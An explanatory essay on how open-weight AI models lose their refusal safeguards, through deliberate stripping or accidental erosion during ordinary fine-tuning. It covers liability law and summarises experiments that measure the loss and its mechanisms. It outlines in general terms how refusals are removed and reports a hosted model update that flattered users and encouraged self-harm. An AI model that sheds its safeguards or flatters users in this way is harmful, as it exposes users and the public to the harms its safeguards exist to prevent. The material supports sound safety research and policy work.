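# Deliberate and accidental removal of AI safeguards, and the governance of open models

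## Open-weight models and how their safeguards are lost

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change. Companies and research groups publish language models, image generators and scientific tools this way. Developers of the major language models usually train them to decline requests for help with serious harm. Some people who download the models undo that training on purpose, while others damage it by accident when adapting a model to ordinary work. Both groups change the weights by similar means, but with very different intentions and knowledge.

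Most of these models are not open source, though news reports often call them that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that drew on more than 100 experts, explains that most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative, a standards body, asks for. Someone who wants to alter a model's safeguards can do so with the weights alone, without the training code or data.

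Open models now trail the best closed ones by a few months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on December 3, 2026 the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Raschka notes that laboratories may have stronger private models, so the actual gap could be larger.

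### Weights, fine-tuning and refusal training

A language model turns the text so far into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The weights are also numbers, stored in a file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller of those two open-weight models has 20.9 billion parameters and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Training the larger one took 2.1 million hours on specialised chips, and anyone can download the result for free.

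To train a model, a developer repeatedly feeds it text, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model with a much smaller set of data, to adapt it to a task such as legal drafting or medical note-taking. If W stands for the weights as released, fine-tuning produces W + ΔW, where ΔW is the change that reduces the error on the new examples.

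Refusal training comes after the main training run and also works by changing the weights. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's answers and further training moves the model towards the kind they rated well. Developers can also act earlier, as OpenAI did when it filtered hazardous biosecurity material out of the text the gpt-oss models learned from, before training the models to refuse.

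The tendency to refuse is therefore stored in the same weights as grammar and arithmetic, with no separate mechanism protecting it. A later weight update ΔW can weaken it, intentionally or not, because the ordinary fine-tuning objective rewards success on the new examples and has no term for preserving old refusals.

### Why nobody can patch, watch or recall a downloaded copy

A company that keeps its weights private and sells access over the internet has defences beyond the model's own training. It can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and withdraw the model (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). Anthropic, for instance, automatically screens queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut accounts, according to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. These measures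 still operate when a user has used prompts to get past the model's trained refusals.

Downloading a model's weights does not include safeguards that run outside the model, such as filters. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that developers can publish filters alongside the weights, but anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. OpenAI titled its gpt-oss document a "model card" instead of a "system card" because other people would build the systems around the models, and some would have to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's hosted products.

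The developer of an open model cannot patch copies that people have already downloaded. It can only publish a better version and hope that people switch, because the old file keeps working. When a company corrects a hosted model, every user gets the correction, since every request goes to the company's machines. The developer of an open model also cannot monitor how copies are used, because they run on other people's hardware and need not send any data back. Researchers are trying to build identifying marks into weights and outputs so that altered versions can be traced to the original model, but Bengio and colleagues list making such marks survive modification as an open problem.

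Recalling a released model is the hardest of all. A host such as Hugging Face, the main public site for storing and sharing models, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier for casual misusers. But deletion doesn't affect copies already on private disks, and Casper and colleagues put downloads of gpt-oss-120b at over 3 million a month. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of the trade in models with their safeguards removed, describes how redistributors spread repackaged copies across separate accounts, file formats and sites, so many copies remain available after the original upload is deleted.

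A model's licence still applies in principle after the model is downloaded. But permissive open-source licences grant such broad rights to use and modify a model that they leave little legal room for restrictions, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Stricter terms may be ignored in practice. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its models, but they were allegedly put to military use anyway, which *Beyond the Binary* (2026) treats as a sign that legal terms give little security once weights are public.

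Users can also get around the safeguards on hosted models through prompting, and some companies sell fine-tuning as a service, which can override a hosted model's refusals. However, the company hosting the model still holds the weights and can close the user's account.

### What open release is valued for

The most obvious attraction of open models is their price. In September 2026 Mozilla, a long-standing advocate of open software, reported that the best open model was three points behind the leading closed model on a common capability index, at 60 percent of the price. But open models are not always cheap to run. Mozilla's developer survey found that they reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed models, and 27 percent of respondents named infrastructure or computing costs as a challenge, more than named any other.

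Privacy is a firmer advantage, because a hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send sensitive records to another company. Open models that run locally are also useful where there is no internet connection. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose diseased cassava leaves with a model small enough to fit on a phone. Groups can also adapt open models for languages that large companies neglect.

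Researchers often need access to a model's weights. Studies of how a model represents ideas internally, for example, require the weights, which a chat window does not expose. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, with enabling independent safety research on a system near the frontier. Much of what people outside the companies know about how safeguards fail comes from open models.

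Open weights also reduce dependence on a few suppliers. In June 2026 the US government allowed only citizens to access two of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic suspended access to one of them, Claude Fable 5. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* connects such restrictions with the growing appeal of open models. A customer with a downloaded model would have kept it, and would want a copy because the developer cannot recall it. Companies can also publish weights without giving up all their income. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and hosted access to models whose weights are public.

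Bengio and colleagues conclude that these benefits may outweigh the added risk of releasing models too weak to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. For stronger models, they describe a test of "marginal risk", the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They also warn that a series of small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up to a large one.

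### Four routes to a model without working safeguards

Deliberate stripping is the best-known way safeguards are lost. Someone retrains the model to comply, or edits the weights directly to suppress refusal, and often publishes the result. Hobbyists do much of this, but companies do it too. Venice.ai, which sells access to a range of AI models, commissioned a stripped version of a model from the French developer Mistral. The stripped version reportedly refuses 2.2 percent of the time, and 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of it on Hugging Face. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that few people need the skill to strip a model, because a professional team can remove the safeguards once and ordinary users can then download the altered version. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that releases open-weight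 models, produced the framework together.

Adapting a model can accidentally remove its safeguards. The 2025 update by Bengio and colleagues describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. This shows that a narrow change can affect a model's behavior widely, but it is an imperfect example of an accident because the training data was itself flawed. Fine-tuning on harmless, widely used datasets can also erode refusals, which is more troubling for a business that has done nothing unusual.

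Weak safeguards can also fail on an ordinary request, without the user altering the model or trying to trick it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. A person in distress could encounter that behaviour just by talking to it. OpenAI was able to restore the earlier version because it hosted the model. In an open-weight release, the same defect would have remained in every copy that its owner did not replace.

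Some models are released with weak safeguards or none. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think-tank's summary of the review, cites a survey of 375 AI tools for biology in which only 3 percent had any safeguards. Among the highest-performing tools, 23 percent had high potential for misuse, and most of those were fully open source. These are specialised scientific programs, so the findings can't be generalised to chat models. A rule against removing safeguards would not affect most of these tools, because they have none.

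A single model can lose its safeguards in more than one of these ways. A business might download a model with weak refusals, weaken them further by fine-tuning it on customer records, and release the product to people who ask it ordinary questions. An investigator who found a harmful answer would need the model's history to tell which step contributed to it.

### Who can see and control what

Six kinds of actor are involved between a model's first training run and its final answer, and one organisation may fill several of these roles. Venice.ai, for example, commissioned a model stripped of its safeguards and also sells access to such models.

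| Actor | What it can see | What it can control |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own tests before release; public download figures afterwards | Training data, refusal training, licence terms, and whether and when to release |
| Downstream developer | Its own fine-tuning data; how people use its product, if it runs the product itself | Testing after each change, extra filters, and whether to adopt a corrected version |
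| Publisher of a removal tool | The tool's function; little of what people do with copies on their own machines | Whether to publish, advertise and maintain the tool |
| Redistributor | The name and description of each model it repackages; requests from users | Which models to repackage, and in which formats |
| Host | Uploaded files, descriptions, accounts and download numbers | Its terms of service, and removal of files and accounts from its own site |
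| User | Their own requests and the answers | Almost everything on a downloaded copy; little on another company's product |

The original developer loses almost all control over a model at release, which is why Tse and colleagues emphasize measures taken beforehand, including staged releases like Z.ai's for GLM-5.3. Hosts keep some control afterwards, but only over their own sites. Redistributors are mostly not the people who strip the safeguards, and some convert models at users' request, so they may know little about a model beyond its label. The label is often explicit that the model no longer refuses requests.

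A model that loses its safeguards by accident carries no such label. The original developer never sees the altered model, and to a host it looks like thousands of other fine-tuned models. The downstream developer is best placed to notice the loss, but will notice only by testing the model's refusals again after fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues add that open models often pass between many parties in several jurisdictions, which makes responsibility for harm hard to trace. Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear who should be held responsible for the harm when someone modifies an open model for a harmful purpose.

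## Why law treats intent, knowledge and carelessness differently

Whether someone who modifies an open model should answer for the resulting harm depends partly on their state of mind. A person who publishes a model that no longer refuses harmful requests may want the harm, expect it, knowingly risk it or never think of it. The *Model Penal Code*, a template for criminal statutes in the United States, defines these four states of mind. According to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*, the Code was meant to persuade legislatures to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which had no fixed meaning, with four defined terms. *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) reviews the law of twenty-five states whose provisions show the Code's influence.

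### Four levels of fault, applied to one act

The Code matches a state of mind to each element of an offence, including the circumstances of the act and its result. If it were an offence to publish a model that no longer refuses harmful requests and thereby cause serious injury, the missing refusals would be a circumstance and the injury would be a result. The table applies the Code's tests for a result to four invented publishers.

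| Level of fault | Test for a result | Invented publisher |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's conscious object | Releases the model so that a group can use it to plan an attack |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | Supplies it to a buyer who has announced the attack, and wants only the fee |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | Knows that criminals are using similar models to break into hospitals, and releases a more capable one anyway |
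| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but is not | Fine-tunes a model for business use and releases it without checking whether it still refuses |

Recklessness and negligence also require a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. An ordinary slip is therefore not a crime under the Code, although a civil court may still award compensation for it. If a statute doesn't specify a level of fault, prosecutors must prove at least recklessness, so carelessness alone is not enough. An honest mistake is a defence when it rules out the required state of mind. For example, a developer who believed that its model still refused harmful requests did not knowingly publish a model without that safeguard.

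A person can have different levels of fault for different elements of the same offence. A hobbyist who deliberately removes a model's refusals intends that change, but may be reckless about injury to others, or not at fault for it at all. Calling a removal "deliberate" therefore does not establish what the person meant or expected to happen afterwards.

### Three kinds of deliberate removal

People who remove safeguards in order to do harm, for example to run a fraud or write malicious software, raise few problems of legal principle. They intend both to remove the model's refusals and to cause injury, and ordinary criminal law already covers fraud and computer intrusion whatever tools the offender used.

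Others remove safeguards for lawful reasons while knowing that some users may do harm. A novelist may be tired of a model that will not write a murder scene, and a company may see a market. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes a Californian startup that advertises AI that "doesn't say no". Such publishers do not want anyone hurt, but a popular model will reach some people who do. Suppose that one downloader in 50,000 uses the model for serious harm. After 100,000 downloads, the chance that at least one person has done so is about 86 percent, and after a million it is almost 100 percent.

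The Code does not specify whether near-certainty about an unidentified victim counts as knowledge. If it did, every large car dealer would knowingly cause road deaths. Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that American courts do not even require car dealers to check whether their customers have valid licences. Recklessness fits this group better, because the test depends on the size of the risk and the reason for taking it. Someone who removes the safeguards from a small model that offers no more help than a search engine is not taking a substantial risk. Publishing a model without safeguards for the sake of franker conversation is much harder to justify if the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital software.

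Researchers and security testers have good reason to remove a model's safeguards and find out what it could do without them, since anyone else who downloads the model can remove them too. Ramakrishnan adds that developers often struggle to discover a model's full abilities before release, and that the best ways to elicit them may be found only later. A tester who keeps the modified copy on a secure machine adds little risk, but publishing it endangers the public as much as if a hobbyist had published it, whatever the tester's purpose. For research, then, keeping the weights contained matters at least as much as motive.

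### Why the remedies differ

The threat of punishment works by influencing people's decisions. Someone deciding whether to strip a model's safeguards and sell it can weigh the likely penalty against the likely income. A firm that has weakened its model's safeguards without noticing has no such decision to make, and raising the penalty for publishing unsafe models will not show the firm that its own model has become unsafe. A warning in the original developer's documentation, a free set of test questions, or fine-tuning software that checks refusals by default could help it find out.

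*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses voluntary guidance as an alternative to new regulation. Guidance would carry less risk of overregulation and could cost downstream developers less. They could also use it to press original developers for information about risks. Voluntary guidance may also have legal effects, since courts can consider it when judging whether a developer exercised reasonable care.

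Advice and default checks don't stop someone determined to remove a model's safeguards, who can ignore the advice and turn off the checks. If a test shows that the model no longer refuses, that person learns that the removal worked.

Liability can still influence careless firms indirectly. A firm cannot choose to avoid an accident it does not foresee, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives it more reason to look for dangers. Ramakrishnan warns that the same prospect can also discourage testing. Test records may help to prove diligence, but they also give a plaintiff's lawyers evidence that the company knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages on top of compensation. If the law treats known defects far more harshly than undiscovered ones, firms have a reason not to test. Ramakrishnan proposes regulation in advance, with government bodies or neutral experts ensuring that frontier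 developers investigate their models' risks. For a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's model, a simple duty to retest would serve the same purpose at much lower cost.

### When a precaution is owed

A company can be liable for carelessness even to people who have no contract with it. A Lawfare article on the liability of AI developers explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk. Both original and downstream developers have this duty, even if they give the model away. *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (Choi, 2026) compares the case for exempting open-source developers to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits over harm they caused.

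How much care is reasonable depends on how the burden of taking it compares with the risk it would reduce. The American judge Learned Hand (1947) expressed this comparison in algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*. The case concerned a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor after men from a tug had adjusted its moorings. The barge drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in it, and sank with a cargo of flour. Nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had left the previous evening and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

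Hand's court held the barge's owner partly responsible for the sinking and left it to bear a third of that loss, though it did not blame the owner for the barge breaking loose. Similarly, a firm may be blameless when fine-tuning accidentally weakens its model's safeguards, but still be at fault for having nobody check them.

In Hand's formula, P is the probability of the injury, L is the size of the loss, and B is the burden of adequate precautions. An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

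B < PL

that is, if the precaution would have cost less than the loss multiplied by its probability. Strictly, the comparison should count only the loss that the precaution would prevent, because no test catches everything.

Suppose a firm has fine-tuned an open-weight model and must decide whether to retest the model's refusals before using it. The firm might offer the model to the public as an assistant, or give it to a few employees to sort invoices. All figures below are invented.

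| Quantity | Public assistant | Invoice sorter |
|---|---|---|
| B: cost of retesting and any repair | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Chance that fine-tuning weakened refusals | 10% | 10% |
| Chance that a weakened model leads to a serious injury | 5% | 0.1% |
| Share of weakened models that the retest catches | 80% | 80% |
| P: chance of an injury that the retest would prevent | 0.4% | 0.008% |
| L: loss if the injury happens | $10 million | $10 million |
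| PL: expected loss prevented | $40,000 | $800 |

The firm gets P by multiplying the three percentages above it. For the public assistant, 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.004, and 0.004 × $10 million = $40,000. That is twice the cost of the retest, so the firm has a duty to run it. For the invoice sorter, the retest would prevent an expected loss of only $800, so the firm can reasonably skip it.

The result depends on the chance that fine-tuning weakened the model. With the other figures unchanged, the firm must retest the public assistant whenever that chance is above 5 percent. Experiments on ordinary fine-tuning help estimate that chance, so they affect what courts can expect of firms. Once the experiments' results are widely known, a developer will also find it harder to argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

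Firms will rarely have such precise numbers, and the formula has critics even when they do. *The Disaggregated Hand Formula*, an article in the *California Law Review*, objects to adding up burdens and losses across many people. It proposes comparing individuals in pairs, starting with the person who bears the heaviest burden and the person who faces the largest expected loss. If the $40,000 is spread evenly over 10,000 users, each faces an expected loss of $4, and whether the firm must retest would depend on how the $20,000 cost of retesting is divided among individual owners or employees. If a handful of suicidal users face most of the same $40,000 expected loss, the case for retesting becomes much stronger.

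A firm might also argue that nobody else in its industry retests, and English law gives this argument some support. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a paper on liability for crimes involving AI agents, cites the *Bolam* rule, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of professional opinion accepts. American law gives the argument less support. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radio receivers were available, regardless of industry custom. By the same reasoning, once a cheap refusal test exists, a firm could have a duty to use it even if most firms do not yet do so.

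### Should intent matter?

Two models with identical weights are equally dangerous whatever their makers intended, which is a fair objection to using intent for every decision. A host deciding whether to take down a model that can help design a pathogen should look at what the model can do, and need not wait to learn why someone altered it. But authorities also have to decide how to treat the maker, and intent helps predict what the maker will do next. A firm that lost its safeguards by accident will probably repair the model once told of the fault, while someone who removed them on purpose is likely to upload the model again elsewhere.

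Intent is also hard to prove, particularly when the publisher is anonymous. Prosecutors must prove it beyond reasonable doubt. A civil plaintiff needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, as a second Lawfare article explains, but still has to find someone to sue. Anonymity can hurt original developers too. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers a developer who argues that a user broke the chain of causation by getting past the safeguards. That developer would have to prove who the user was and what they did, and possibly that the safeguards had been adequate.

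However, courts can infer purpose without a confession, from how someone designed a product, advertised it and helped people to use it. The US Supreme Court relied on such evidence in March 2026, when it decided whether the internet provider Cox was liable for customers who pirated music. According to Stanford Fair Use's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) quotes the court's view that "mere knowledge" of how customers will use a service is not enough. The court found no evidence that Cox had promoted or marketed its service for piracy.

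*Cox* is a copyright case, so it can only suggest how courts might treat the suppliers of stripped models. Under its test, a publisher who recommends a model for fraud and coaches buyers in using it would be liable, but one who knows about the fraud and keeps quiet probably would not. The tailoring branch would rarely apply, since it covers only services without substantial lawful uses, and a stripped language model can still translate letters and write recipes. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that Justice Sotomayor, who wrote separately, would have kept a broader test based on material contribution to the wrong.

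Marketing is the easiest sign of a publisher's intent to read, but also the easiest to change. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks but left up many others that could serve the same purpose. To avoid removal, a publisher can write a blander description without changing the weights. Design choices and the support a publisher gives to users are harder to disguise. For a company, internal documents may be better evidence still. *Operational Agency* notes that American courts admit a company's safety reports and risk analyses as proof of what it knew.

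Another objection is that the victim suffers the same loss whether the publisher was malicious or careless. Strict liability addresses this by requiring compensation without proof of fault. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares frontier AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. The law makes people who use dynamite or keep tigers pay for the resulting damage even if they took every reasonable precaution. Under such a rule, someone harmed by a model stripped of its safeguards would not have to prove anything about its maker's state of mind.

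Ramakrishnan considers strict liability for misuse far too broad. It would make a developer pay whenever a criminal used its model to send malicious emails faster, and would discourage useful products whose benefits go mostly to other people. It can also fail to encourage care when the possible loss exceeds what the developer is worth. Suppose one way of releasing a model carries a 1 percent risk of a $1 trillion loss, and a more profitable way carries a 1 percent risk of a $5 trillion loss. A developer worth less than $1 trillion would go bankrupt in either disaster, so strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. A negligence rule does give it a reason, because it might escape liability by showing that it took care.

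Weil, quoted by Ramakrishnan, answers the worry about lost benefits by proposing direct subsidies for useful AI development. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not help with particular features, because a developer would still gain by making its model refuse any request that might lead to a claim. For now, courts are likely to decide against Weil. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo says they are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they see AI as socially useful. Strict liability would also compensate nobody if the defendant were an anonymous hobbyist with no money.

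Strict liability is also harder to justify in criminal law, which aims to punish rather than compensate. The *Model Penal Code* allows liability without fault only for minor violations and for offences where a legislature has plainly chosen it.

If accidents bring lighter consequences, people who acted deliberately will claim that they had an accident. A publisher could strip a model on purpose, then say that the refusals disappeared during routine fine-tuning. The Code partly addresses this by treating a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists as knowing it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. A developer who suspects that the refusals are gone and avoids checking for that reason can therefore be treated as having known. A false excuse may also count against the person who gives it. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand treated the barge attendant's fabricated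 story as evidence that the man had no good reason for his absence. A publisher whose claim of accident succeeds may still be liable for negligence.

These rules do not cover people who never suspected anything because they never looked. Only a duty to test would cover them, and lawmakers must then decide who should bear it. Derek Slater (2026), in *Supporting Openness & Safety*, argues that obligations should reflect an actor's "actual knowledge and control". Slater's main example is a 2025 California law that required operating system providers to collect users' ages when they set up accounts. Apple and Microsoft could do that, but many volunteer projects that distribute Linux, a free operating system, have no central accounts. Legislators revised the law to exclude anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets others copy, redistribute and modify it.

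On this principle, the downstream developer is responsible for retesting a model after fine-tuning it, and the original developer's duties apply before release. A host can fairly be held responsible for files it has examined or received complaints about, but not for what people do with their own copies.

If duties depended only on current knowledge and control, a company could reduce them by declining to test its model or by releasing the weights. Duties should therefore extend to what an actor could easily have found out, and to control that it had before giving it up. The California exemption depends on licence terms, which are only a rough guide to what a distributor knows or controls. If legislators copied it into a law on AI safeguards, someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards could qualify by publishing the model under a permissive licence.

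## Experiments on accidental loss of safeguards

Whether a firm should have retested its model depends partly on how often and how much ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) made early measurements of this in their much-cited paper *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained two chat models of the time, Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo, on data that any developer might choose. The datasets included Alpaca and Dolly, which are public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct, which is used to train language models to answer questions about pictures.

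Before and after training, the researchers gave each model 330 requests that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 graded the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that received a 5. For the last row, the team ran a hostile experiment, training the same models on 100 examples of compliance with harmful requests.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
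|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

Harmless data did much less damage than hostile data. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 received the worst grade on one request in six. That would disappoint someone who wanted a model without refusals, but it is a serious failure rate for a public product. Qi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for high school students whose developer trusts the original model's safety training and does not check it again. They also found that training with larger and less stable weight updates made the loss of safeguards worse, so a clumsy developer runs a higher risk.

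In *The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity*, Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) looked for similar changes in models that people had already published. They measured toxicity, meaning abusive speech about groups, instead of willingness to help with crime. In their own experiments they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that needs less compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. One pass over the Dolly dataset raised the share of toxic outputs from 1.1 to 8.8 percent in Google's Gemma-2B, but made no clear difference to Llama-2.

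The published models were just as hard to predict. A customer-support version of Gemma-2B produced toxic text 2.4 percent of the time, about twice as often as the original, while a version of Llama-3.1 adapted for German hardly changed. A Gemma-2-2B model whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals produced toxic text 0.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.6 percent for the original, so a low toxicity score does not prove that refusals are intact. None of the community-tuned models had published safety results.

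### Why one test score can mislead

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues at Canada's National Research Council tested whether such measurements were repeatable. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a Mistral model on Alpaca and Dolly. They repeated each run five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training such as the order of examples. Together with a side experiment, this produced 150 saved versions. They gave each version the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a public test, and used an automated judge to count how many it fulfilled.

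Fine-tuning on either dataset made both models substantially more compliant, but the size of the increase varied with the random seed. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model fulfilled 73 percent of the requests with one seed and 82 percent with another. A single model's responses could also vary between attempts. Asked to insult Asian students, one version produced a rebuke on one try and racist abuse on another.

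The absolute scores call for some caution. The paper describes both starting models as instruction-tuned, but it links to the base versions, which Meta and Mistral released without that training. If the team used those versions, the models had fewer refusals to lose.

Because results vary between seeds, a developer's test result applies only to the model file tested, not to a model retrained on the same data. Answers to the same question also vary, which is a reason to ask each question several times, at the settings customers will use.

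A single retest can still catch a large loss. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 16 percent of prohibited requests. At that rate, the chance that 20 randomly chosen requests produce no harmful answers is 0.84²⁰, or about 3 percent. Small changes are much harder to establish. If the true rate is 5 percent, the rate measured on 440 requests will often fall anywhere from 3 to 7 percent by chance.

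In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, from the same institute as Fraser, partly qualify the earlier result. They trained four chat models on tasks with checkable answers and found that safety usually fell during the first passes over the data and then recovered. By the end, only the smallest model was less safe on average than at the start. Results also depended on the choice of test. An eight-billion-parameter Llama trained on school mathematics scored as safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of plainly malicious requests.

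Automated judges also made mistakes. Models that Vishnubhotla and colleagues had trained to answer multiple-choice questions sometimes replied to dangerous requests with a single letter, and the judge marked many of these meaningless replies as unsafe. *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) describes a scoring program that searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but" and missed them when the model used a curly apostrophe. This error inflated one model's apparent failure rate several times over and falsely suggested a collapse in its safeguards. Developers would catch both kinds of error by reading a sample of the answers.

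### How often newer models lose their refusals

Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on five harmless datasets, producing 138 altered versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

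Most of the difference came from the type of data. Of 90 versions trained on general or coding instructions, 81 crossed the 10-point line. Of 48 trained on school mathematics or medical exam questions, only 3 did, and all 3 were versions of the same model trained on mathematics. One Llama model that had refused to explain how to rob a bank offered a plan after training on the Alpaca instruction dataset, but still refused after training on mathematics problems. Chance again affected the results, which varied by up to 26 points between random seeds.

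Business data can be as damaging as Alpaca. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes training on 5,000 real booking messages from customers and staff. The average share of clear refusals on SORRY-Bench fell from 42.6 percent to single digits, and the loss was worst when the messages contained personal information. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* covers nine languages and reports that harmful compliance rose fourfold in some settings, depending on the languages used for training and testing. A firm that serves customers in Polish could therefore miss a problem by testing only in English. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that the effect also occurs in models that process speech.

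Other researchers found little or no overall loss. Paramkusham adapted three very small models to healthcare, law and finance, and in the two with safety training the rate of harmful compliance rose by only 3.3 points on average. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) compares 14 published medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models were safer, and there was no significant difference overall. In *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (2026), Khan, Winecoff and colleagues examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, and found large changes in both directions. The same model often improved on one safety test and got worse on another.

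These results are compatible if the form of the training data matters more than its subject. Alpaca trains a model to answer open-ended requests helpfully and contains no examples of refusals. Exam questions are answered with a letter or a number, so they give the model less practice at complying with whatever a user wants. On this evidence, training on open-ended helpful answers is likely to cause some loss of safeguards, while training on exam-style tasks could but probably won't. The 138 versions are not a sample of what companies do, so 84 in 138 is not an industry-wide rate.

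### How harmless data displaces refusals

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that refusal training adds only a narrow link between recognising a harmful request and declining it. They argue that harmless fine-tuning breaks this link but leaves the recognition in place.

They measured narrowness by calculating how sensitive the right answer is to small changes in the weights. For each example i, the gradient gᵢ records how much a small change in each weight would alter the log-probability of the right answer. Averaging gᵢgᵢᵀ over the examples gives a matrix called the empirical Fisher information. Its eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … measure the sensitivity along separate directions of change. The share belonging to the most sensitive direction is

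R = λ₁ / (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ₆₄)

with both parts summed over the blocks of weights in the model. R was 0.49 for refusals and 0.27 for science questions. Refusals therefore depended more heavily on a few directions, and a small weight change along one of them could disturb refusals far more than scientific knowledge.

After the team fine-tuned a model on 100 Alpaca examples, the highest sensitivity in part of its last layer rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. The team copied the last layer's internal state from the original model into the fine-tuned model as it began to answer. This restored 96.9 percent of the original preference for opening with a refusal rather than compliance, which is good evidence that the damage lay near the output.

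Cao and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another method. For each original model, they trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal state, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. At the end of the user's request, the same probe still separated the two in all 138 altered versions. Just before the answer began, the separation had shrunk to a median of 38 percent of its original size in the models with weakened refusals. Those models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but were less likely to refuse the harmful ones.

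Forgetting does not fully explain how new training weakens a model's safeguards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, describes the idea that safety training is a "wrapper" around abilities the model keeps. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists related possible explanations: that refusal training mainly affects the first few words of an answer, that it occupies a small part of the weights, or that the much larger main training pulls the model back toward its earlier behavior.

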